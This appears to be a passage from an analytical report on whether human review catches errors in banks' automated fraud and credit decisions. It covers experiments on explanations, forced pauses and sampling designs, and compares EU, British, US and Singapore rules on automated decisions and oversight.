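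Suppose a bank blocks 1,000 payments, of which 600 are fraudulent and 400 legitimate. Only 100 of the legitimate customers complain. If the bank counts every other block as a fraud prevented, it records 900 correct decisions and 100 mistakes. Its measured precision is 90%, but its true precision is 60%. If it trains its next model on these records, the model will learn to block customers like the 300 whose legitimate payments were recorded as fraud.

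Lenders never see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so a lender can look very accurate because it refused everyone it might have been wrong about. The records of both the Chinese lender and the American car lender had this gap. The FCA's record-keeping only partly solves the problem for payments, because a record that a bank refused a delayed payment doesn't show whether the refusal was correct.

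Flag-and-hold provides more information, but only about the payments that reviewers release. If they release the safest-looking ones, the results don't show whether they were right to hold the rest. Flag-and-release provides the most information, though not always quickly. Frontier Economics cites data from 594 cases suggesting that investment scam victims may take an average of 18 months to report what happened, so a bank that marks a payment as honest because nobody has reported it within six months could easily be wrong.

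### Letting a random sample through

A bank can fill this gap by releasing a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block. If staff instead pick the payments that look safest, the sample will have a lower fraud rate than the rest of the blocked payments.

Suppose the bank releases 400 payments and 240 turn out to be fraudulent. It can then estimate that 60% of its blocks are correct, give or take about five percentage points. At the earlier costs of $1,000 per missed fraud and $100 per false positive, releasing a payment costs an average of $560 more than blocking it, or $224,000 for all 400. This is expensive, but a large bank could lose more by using the wrong threshold for years.

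The bank could spend less by sampling mostly from payments just above its blocking threshold. At a 29.3% risk of fraud, a release costs only about $222 more than a block. These are also the payments for which the threshold is most likely to be wrong. The bank would have to record each payment's chance of release and weight the results to match. If it releases one in 20 payments of some kind, each released payment counts as 20.

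Random release is much easier to defend for stolen cards than for authorised scams. A bank can fully refund a card fraud, often before the customer notices. But Frontier Economics cites a survey in which 85% of scam victims reported long-term effects, and a refund doesn't undo the distress. A bank that knowingly let a likely scam continue would be experimenting on its customers. Anti-money-laundering law could also forbid it from releasing money it suspects is already in a criminal's account.

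For those cases, the bank could instead thoroughly investigate a random sample of its blocks by phoning the customers and checking who received the money. The investigators should not see the original verdict until they have reached their own, or they might repeat it. Michigan's review was a much larger version of this, but it came years too late for the people it cleared.

A lender could approve small loans for a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If 30% of them default, and a default costs ten times what a good loan earns, a trial of 400 loans would lose about as much as 920 good loans of the same size earn. The lender would also be lending to people it expects to struggle, so it would have to keep the amounts small and exclude anyone who clearly couldn't afford the repayments. It wouldn't learn whether it was right to refuse the people it excluded.

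## Ways of arranging review so that errors are caught

Supporters and critics of human review disagree most clearly about whether a bank can arrange review so that reviewers catch the errors that matter. If it can, weak results like those in the European Commission's experiment are a reason to redesign the review; otherwise, the bank should rely more on its models and thresholds.

Reviewers who become more suspicious of everything will catch more errors, so a fair test also has to measure how much correct advice they reject and how long they take. Few tests measure all three, and fewer still involve people who work in finance.

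### Explanations for professional fraud analysts

Two experiments tested explanations on the same three professional fraud analysts. The analysts judged real purchases that a large online retailer's conventional scoring model had placed in the range sent for human review. Each explanation listed the six features that had affected the score most.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first gave the analysts only the purchase details, then added the model's score, then added explanations from three common methods. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with purchases the analysts had not seen. They also let the analysts escalate cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work, and added two kinds of fake explanation. One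 listed features chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the purchase time.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 |
| Details, score and real explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 |
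| Details, score and random explanation | – | – | 83% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant explanation | – | – | 81% | 62 |

The score made the analysts less accurate in 2021 but more accurate in 2022. One difference is that half of the purchases in the 2021 sample were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts normally review. People who expect few frauds will miss many in such a sample.

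That explains the low accuracy in 2021 but not the effect of the score. If the analysts in 2021 had made errors at the same rates but 15% of the purchases had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 77% with details only, 72% with the score and 78–80% with explanations. The 77% matches the 2022 experiment, but the 72% is still ten points below it. Chance may account for some of the gap, since the first two stages in 2021 had only 200 purchases each, compared with 500 per condition in 2022. The analysts also went through the stages in the same order each time, so practice could have affected either set of results.

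Real explanations did not make analysts significantly more accurate than they were with the score alone in either experiment. In the 2022 experiment, real explanations also slowed the analysts down, and fake ones worked about as well.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also estimated the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would earn. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase and a blocked honest purchase costs 0.8 times its value. The loss was 9.5% with details only, 8.9% with the score and 9.7–11.6% with real explanations. These differences could be due to chance. Approving everything would have lost about 13%, if fraudulent and honest purchases were similar in size. The analysts therefore reduced losses, before counting their pay, but the explanations didn't help them reduce losses further.

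Explanations did make the analysts feel more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27–36% with real explanations. But they caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38–41% with explanations. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so this drop could be chance too, but a bank shouldn't assume that an unhelpful explanation is harmless.

Asking analysts whether they like a tool is a poor way to test it. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), four fraud analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, tried a dashboard that explained each alert and showed similar past cases. They rated its usefulness 5.6 out of 7 on average, but the evaluation did not measure whether they made better decisions.

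Morar, Baber and colleagues (2019), in *Drilling into dashboards*, studied how people respond when a computer names the fraud pattern that a card payment seems to fit. Participants could check the recommendation on a dashboard of relevant data. They adapted their decisions to the computer's confidence, and opened further windows even when they didn't need to. Their checking is encouraging, but adapting to a computer's confidence helps only if that confidence is well calibrated.

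There are so few studies like these partly because banks are secretive. *The design of user interfaces for the SPEEDD prototype*, a report on screens for fraud analysts, had to rely on published research and informal conversations with bank staff.

### Other kinds of explanation

A different format might work better than a list of features. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four formats with 288 online participants, who decided whether to approve loans with help from a conventional model:

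- Similar applicants and the model's predictions for them.
- The weight of each feature in the prediction.
- An if-then rule that would lead to the same prediction.
- Counterfactuals, which show what changes to the application would reverse the prediction.

Two other groups saw the model's prediction without an explanation, or no prediction at all. No format significantly improved accuracy by the strict standard the researchers had set in advance. Counterfactuals came closest, and a follow-up analysis suggested that they did help, although participants found them harder to understand than feature weights. Counterfactuals are therefore worth testing again, but this evidence isn't enough to justify redesigning a bank's loan screens.

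The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. High confidence more than tripled the odds that a participant would follow the prediction. But in the eight test cases, the model was right in two of the four where it was confident and three of the other four. Cau and Spano had deliberately included many errors, so a bank's model should do better. Still, participants followed a misleading confidence figure, so a bank that displays one has to make sure that predictions with higher confidence are more often right.

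### Deciding first and other forced pauses

Reviewers who must reach their own view before seeing the model's answer have to look at the evidence, and will notice if the model disagrees with them. Designers call features like this cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forced pauses in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where people used AI advice to change the ingredients of meals and reduce carbohydrates. The pauses reduced over-reliance on the AI more than ordinary explanations did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that the pauses that worked best also tended to be the most frustrating.

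Deciding before seeing the model's advice improved results for Green and Chen's online workers, but volunteers in the study by He and colleagues still often gave in to wrong advice. The fraud analysts in the 2022 experiment took 28 seconds longer per case without the model's score than with it. If deciding first adds that much, it would add about eight hours to the queue of 1,079 alerts described earlier, or roughly one analyst's working day. A bank could limit the added time by having reviewers decide first only on a random sample of cases. Recording their answers before and after they see the model's advice would show how often they abandon correct decisions and how often they fix wrong ones, which an override rate can't show.

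Ghosh and colleagues tested newer kinds of pause on 214 people who reviewed a language model's work. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained planted errors. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to continue.

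The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues present this as the most effective pause. But the group did significantly better only than the what-if group, and not significantly better than the group with no pause. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people with no pause. That contradicts the claim that looking for assumptions worked best, so the experiment doesn't show that either question would protect a bank. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although that group accepted the most flawed drafts.

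### Evidence without a verdict

A language model can also help a reviewer find evidence without suggesting a conclusion. The reviewer spends less time searching but still has to make the decision.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on online raters who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The results below cover 280 sentences for which the fact-checker gave low confidence levels and was right only about 60% of the time.

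| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing raters only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but misled raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict would probably produce fewer errors overall on easy cases, where the AI is nearly always right. Hiding the verdict makes more sense for the uncertain cases in a review band.

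Once the raters had practice, evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with its confidence level made them less accurate. In this later round, people from the same pool who worked without help got 83% of all the sentences right, up from 75% in the first round. Fraud analysts have far more practice than these raters, so evidence alone might add little to their accuracy, though it could still save them time.

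Banks could, at little cost, try showing analysts the evidence a language model collects without its verdict. In the FAA Framework of Shuster and colleagues, a separate component produces the final verdict, so a bank could leave that part out. There seems to be no published test of this with fraud analysts. The evidence can still be misleading if it is incomplete. For example, if the model's output omits that a customer's phone number changed yesterday, the remaining evidence may make a stolen account look normal. Analysts would still need access to the full records and enough time to search them.

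### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources let a reviewer check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such links with 308 people who answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a language model. Each of the model's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and half of the answers were wrong.

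The last column of the table estimates how accurate participants would be with a better model, assuming they would follow its right and wrong answers as often as in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy with a model that is right half the time | Accuracy with a model that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
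| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people follow the model's answers more often, whether they were right or wrong. Sources made people follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often. Sources alone worked best in the experiment, where the model was unreliable. With a model that is right 90% of the time, adding an explanation would be better, because people would accept more additional right answers than wrong ones. A bank that cares much more about missing errors than about rejecting good advice might still prefer sources alone.

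Even with sources, people accepted 68% of the wrong answers. They opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and sources added between 11 and 30 seconds per question. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong on their own, so a loan officer with relevant experience should reject wrong answers more often. But the sources were real and mostly accurate, which a bank can't assume. In Ali and colleagues' credit-memo pilot, many citations did not support the text.

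Contradictions in an explanation also made people less likely to follow a wrong answer. For example, one response put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so the finding depends on very few examples. But it fits the result in *The Power of Disagreement* that conflicting reasons helped loan officers override an algorithm in the right cases.

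Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such contradictions for users. A bank could have software compare every figure in a credit memo with the applicant's file and mark any that conflict. But a consistent memo can still be wrong, and reviewers may check less carefully when the software marks nothing, so the bank would also have to test whether they do.

### Splitting a case into smaller questions

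A reviewer may find it easier to check several small claims than to judge a whole case. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, split difficult questions into about nine parts each. The model answered every part, sent a person the parts on which it was less than 80% confident, and then combined all the answers.

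Compared with people who answered the whole question without help, accuracy changed as follows:

| Type of question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reading a long text | +25 points |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 points |
| Searching for facts | +10 points |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | None |
| Graduate-level science | −42 points |

The failure on deception matters most for fraud. The model produced questions about a conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, but none about whether someone in it was being deceptive. A bank's model could do the same with a customer who is paying a fake builder. It might check that the builder's company exists, that the price is reasonable and that the customer owns a house, but not whether a criminal is telling the customer what to say. To avoid this, a bank could write the most important questions itself and require a person to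 answer them in every case.

These results are rough because the researchers tested splitting only on the questions where the model was least confident, which left at most about ten from each deception dataset. The participants were also members of the public.

The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the same questions, with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the model was right but by only five when it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first answer they saw. The experiment by Jain and colleagues included a similar condition, with one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This didn't increase over-trust, but it didn't improve accuracy either.

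These results give some support to human review, because people sometimes noticed manipulation and everyday signs of fraud that the model missed, though the model was better at spotting technical threats. But it is hard to know when to ask a person, because the model's confidence predicted its mistakes on the deception questions no better than chance.

### Checks on the reviewers themselves

Banks can also change how they manage reviewers. Most of these measures are recommendations, and the evidence from finance is thin.

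| Measure | Closest evidence | Tested in finance? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Laboratory experiments that counted how many errors people caught | No published test found; Ali and colleagues define the measure but did not use it |
| Blind second review | Groups of independent fact-checkers | No published test found |
| Caseload limits | Chinese loan officers added less profit at busy times | Only as a correlation |
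| Feedback on outcomes | Students learned to distrust a bad language model | Partly, with mixed results, when a Chinese lender began to count defaults |
| Audits of overrides | Field studies that analysed past overrides | Recommended, but no test of whether audits improve decisions |

A bank could measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by planting errors in the alerts they review. It would need about 80 planted errors to measure a catch rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points. If it planted an error in one of every 50 alerts, the queue of 1,079 would contain about 22, so four such queues would be enough. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 80 alerts with planted errors would take about 13 hours.

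The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught mistyped numbers far more often than misapplied definitions, so a bank that planted only mistyped numbers would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. The bank should also include correct advice, to see how much of it reviewers reject, and make sure that no planted case affects a real customer.

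In a **blind second review**, another person decides the case without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Jain and colleagues provide the closest evidence. On the difficult sentences, individual raters who saw evidence but no verdict were 75% accurate, while the majority answer of several raters was 85% accurate. If their mistakes had been independent, a group of five would have reached about 90%, so some sentences apparently misled many raters in the same way. The group also needed more than 20 minutes of work per sentence.

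Taking a majority vote can catch fewer frauds than a single reviewer would if all the reviewers see the same bad advice. Suppose each reviewer working alone catches 80% of frauds. A majority of three independent reviewers would catch about 90%. Now suppose all three see a language model's report that wrongly labels every payment legitimate, and each accepts it half the time. Each reviewer then catches 40% of the frauds, and the majority catches only 35%. Second reviewers therefore need to work without seeing the model's verdict or their colleague's.

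Fraud analysts can already get a second review by escalating a case to a senior colleague, who may call the customer. In the 2022 experiment, showing analysts the model's score reduced escalations from 5.9% of cases to 2.2%. That saved time, but fewer cases got the more thorough check. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that senior analysts take ten minutes and always decide correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a bank would lose.

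**Caseload limits** would give reviewers time to check. The fraud analysts took an average of 51 seconds per case with the model's score, or about 70 cases an hour without a break. At that speed, they could hardly open several sources or phone a customer. But He and colleagues' loan experiment showed that extra time doesn't guarantee better checks. A bank could randomly assign analysts different caseloads and plant errors to see whether those with lighter caseloads catch more.

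**Feedback on outcomes** can teach reviewers how often a model is wrong, but it can also make them accept a good model's rare mistakes more often, as it did with the students Jones and colleagues studied. Showing reviewers specific errors that they or their colleagues missed, and the evidence that would have revealed them, would probably be more useful than giving them the model's overall accuracy.

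**Audits of overrides** check the cases in which reviewers rejected the model's recommendation. Lu and the EU Policy Lab both recommend them.

An audit that covers only overrides can't detect over-trust, because the errors over-trust causes are in cases where the reviewer agreed with the model. Take the earlier example of a model that gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong and a reviewer who makes 40 overrides, 30 of them correct. Auditing every override would find the reviewer's ten new mistakes but none of the 70 model errors that the reviewer accepted. To detect those, the bank would also have to audit a random sample of the other 960 cases, using auditors who decide each case before seeing the model's recommendation. About 7% of those cases contain an error, so a sample of 100 should turn up about seven.

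## What the law requires of human review, and what the requirement achieves

A bank can comply with the law on human review even if its reviewers catch very few of a model's errors. The EU, Britain, the United States and Singapore all have rules or guidance that affect automated decisions in finance. None of them requires a person to decide every case or sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

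| Rule | What a bank has to provide | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A human decision, or an automated one that fits an exception | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation and a human review for applicants who ask | National laws due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Competent staff who can oversee and override credit-scoring systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
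| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, a chance to object and human review on request | In force since February 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| US guidance on model risk | Testing and monitoring of conventional models | Not binding; excludes generative AI |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Controls in proportion to the risk | Start in October 2027 |

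### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank can still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When a bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer have a person intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

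Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a bank pays someone to approve whatever the software recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. OQ asked the bureau what data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

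The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On those facts, the CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in granting credit. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, and the bank generally could not have explained it because it would not have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

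The ruling concerned a bureau that sold scores to separate lenders. It probably also matters when a bank's staff review the bank's own model, although the CJEU didn't decide that question. If a loan officer refuses nearly every applicant with a low score, the score plays much the same role as SCHUFA's did. A reviewer's over-trust could then turn what looks like a human decision into an automated one, and the bank would need one of the exceptions.

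Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the result depended on the factual finding about how banks used the scores. A bank that wants to show that its reviewers really decide therefore needs separate figures for applicants with low scores. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants get a low score, and officers refuse 196 of them. The officers also refuse 150 of the 800 applicants with acceptable scores. Overall, they depart from the score in 154 cases, or 15%, which makes them look independent. But they depart from it in only four of the 200 low-score cases, or 2%, and these are the cases that resemble OQ's.

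The CJEU didn't say what percentage counts as "almost all". It considered how much influence the score had, not whether following it was sensible, so Green's objection to treating disagreement as proof of oversight applies here too.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EU governments were due to vote on the wider package in June 2026 but postponed the vote because they disagreed about the package's content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

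The revised Consumer Credit Directive is newer and avoids some of the argument about the word "solely". As Langenbucher notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services*, it deals with consumers' rights when AI produces a score. It applies whenever a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. The bank must therefore review the decision again if asked, however diligent its first reviewer was. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, so it wouldn't have helped the couple on parental leave.

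### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act is unusual because it names automation bias. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
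- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the bank using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before using a credit-scoring system for the first time, the bank must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights and describe how that oversight will work. A bank that builds its own credit assistant on a general-purpose language model will usually count as the provider too, so it must also meet the design duties.

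These duties cover much of what a good reviewer needs, but they don't require the bank to measure how often reviewers accept wrong advice. Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had trained to use AI, and planted errors still appear to have misled them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for credit decisions.

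The Act also covers less of a bank's work than one might expect:

| Use of a language model | High-risk under the credit-scoring rule? |
|---|---|
| Assessing whether a person can repay a loan | Yes |
| Drafting a credit memo about a company | No, because the rule covers only natural persons |
| Investigating a suspected card fraud | No, because the rule excepts systems for detecting financial fraud |
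| Sorting the documents in a person's loan application | Possibly not, if the task is narrow and the model doesn't profile the applicant |

Some systems will be hard to classify. A language model could check an applicant's payslips for forgery, which is fraud detection, and comment in the same report on whether the applicant can afford the loan. The bank would be unwise to treat the whole report as exempt.

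The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a new date of 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other uses on the same list. Private companies' systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the duties. It is unclear whether switching to a supplier's newer language model would count as a significant change.

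The Act's AI literacy duty already applies to fraud teams as well as lenders. It originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the amendment, companies only have to take measures to support its development. A short course could satisfy the amended duty without making staff better at noticing a model's mistakes.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

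Britain kept a version of Article 22 after it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new one generally allows them, but keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

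If a lender's software refuses an applicant without meaningful human involvement, the lender must tell the applicant about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. A reviewer who approves every recommendation without reading the file probably doesn't count as meaningful involvement, so these safeguards would still apply. British lenders now have less reason to keep such a reviewer, because they can openly let the model decide and spend the money saved on handling complaints. By contrast, an EU lender that admits its review isn't meaningful has to show that an exception allows the automated decision.

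This could be an improvement if the original review caught nothing. It could also leave customers worse off, because refused applicants have to learn of the right, use it and persuade someone.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant whom a lender refuses to the specific, principal reasons, but it doesn't require the lender to have a human reviewer. The lender normally has to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either include the reasons or explain how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

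The official commentary on these rules covers lenders that combine scores with human judgement:

| How the lender refused the application | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score was too low | The factors the system scored |
| The score was acceptable, but a person refused | The factors the person considered |
| The score fell into a "gray band", and a person then refused | Both |

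The gray band is what earlier sections call the review band. If a reviewer there simply accepts the model's recommendation, the lender will have trouble giving honest reasons for the human part of the decision, because the reviewer had none. A language model could easily supply a plausible reason, such as unstable income, even if the decision depended on the applicant's existing debts. A letter giving that reason would break the rule, which requires the actual reasons.

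Accurate reasons can help an applicant catch a mistake that the reviewer missed. For example, an applicant refused over a missed payment may be able to prove that they made it. But applicants usually can't tell whether the lender weighed correct facts badly. The rule also generally doesn't cover card payments that a bank declines at checkout, so it offers little protection to people whom a fraud system blocks by mistake.

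### American guidance leaves out language models

US regulators have separate guidance on how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong. The main document dated from 2011. On 17 April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a replacement jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

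The new guidance covers how banks should develop, test, monitor and govern models, including those they buy from suppliers. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. A typical fraud desk could therefore have three kinds of software, only one of which the guidance covers:

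1. A fixed rule marks a payment as unusual. The guidance doesn't apply.
2. A conventional model scores the payment. The guidance applies.
3. A language model investigates the alert and recommends a verdict. The guidance doesn't apply.

The reviewer sees the language model's report last, and it may influence them most. Language models are excluded from the guidance, but banks still need controls for them. According to a footnote that Roval AI quotes in *SR 26-2 lands*, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls for tools outside the guidance. This leaves each bank to decide what those controls should be, including whether to test its reviewers.

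Even where the guidance applies, it isn't binding, and the OCC says supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says it expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

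More rules may follow, because the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. The Financial Express reported in June 2026 that the regulators had signalled closer scrutiny of lenders' AI, but noted that a request for information doesn't create new rules.

### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's guidelines cover what the American guidance leaves out. The country's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued them on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), institutions have to set clear accountability for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and match their controls to the level of risk. These are supervisory expectations, so failing to meet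 one isn't an offence in itself, but MAS can count the failure against an institution when assessing it.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions also answer for AI that outside companies develop or run, so a bank couldn't defend a bad refusal by blaming its language-model supplier. This matters because most firms in the Bank of England survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

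According to Fintech News Singapore, the November 2025 draft listed human oversight among the controls on a system's life cycle and called for institutions to assess each system's risk by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Measuring reliance is useful because the same mistake does more harm when nobody checks it. But an institution's reliance on a system is different from a reviewer's over-trust in it. A bank could rate its reliance as low because a person signs off on every case, and never discover that this person accepts whatever the system recommends.

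Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists October 2027 as the start date for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for those on life-cycle controls. If human oversight is still among the life-cycle controls, as it was in the draft, banks have until October 2028 to meet that part. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents.

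### What enforcement has shown

Courts have sometimes rejected a company's claim that a person made the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic. A bank that freezes accounts on a language model's advice could face the same objection.

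Penalties in finance have focused more on explanations than on human review. Berlin's data-protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for refusing to properly explain to a customer with a good credit score and a high regular income why its software had rejected their credit card application. Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 in 2025 over similar failures.

These cases show that authorities will act when a company hides its reasons or exaggerates the human role. The cases don't show that review reduces mistakes, because neither the court nor the authorities compared error rates with and without a reviewer. It is also hard to infer much from so few cases.

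Some senior regulators seem to doubt that human review is the right requirement. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that overall accountability matters more. A letter in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), argues that a human in the loop isn't enough by itself, and that banks should check whether their escalation points still match the risks as AI agents take on new tasks.

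### Presence and harm

Most of the records a bank keeps to show it complied with the law describe what its reviewers did, and evidence that customers were better off is much harder to collect.

| Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| A reviewer's name and the time on each file | Somebody opened the case |
| The share of recommendations that reviewers override | Reviewers sometimes disagree with the model |
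| Overrides compared with later outcomes | Whether those disagreements were usually right |
| Similar cases with and without compulsory review | Whether review changed the number of wrong decisions |

It is unclear whether any regulator has collected the last kind of evidence for fraud or credit decisions. The closest comparisons have serious gaps. Michigan made human review of unemployment fraud cases compulsory in 2015, but the evidence that problems continued comes from complaints and backlogs rather than a count of errors before and after the change. The European Commission's experiment randomly varied whether professionals had a model, so it did not test the effect of adding a human reviewer to a model.

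The share of appeals that succeed can also mislead. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 100 applicants, and the law only requires review on request. If 10% of them ask and the reviewer corrects 80% of those cases, the appeal success rate among them looks excellent, but the lender has corrected only eight of the 100 mistakes. In general,

share of mistakes corrected = share of wrongly refused applicants who ask × share of those cases the reviewer corrects.

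The lender could instead have a person review every refusal before it takes effect. A reviewer who catches 30% of the mistakes would correct 30, nearly four times as many as review on request. But one who catches only 5% would correct five, which is fewer than review on request and costs far more. Review on request has the advantage that applicants can supply facts the first reviewer never saw, but it helps only people who know their rights and have the time to use them.

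If some lenders stop reviewing refusals after Britain's change in the law in February 2026 while similar lenders continue, researchers could compare how wrongful refusals, defaults and successful complaints changed in each group. They would have to allow for other changes, particularly because lenders that drop review may adopt a better model at the same time.

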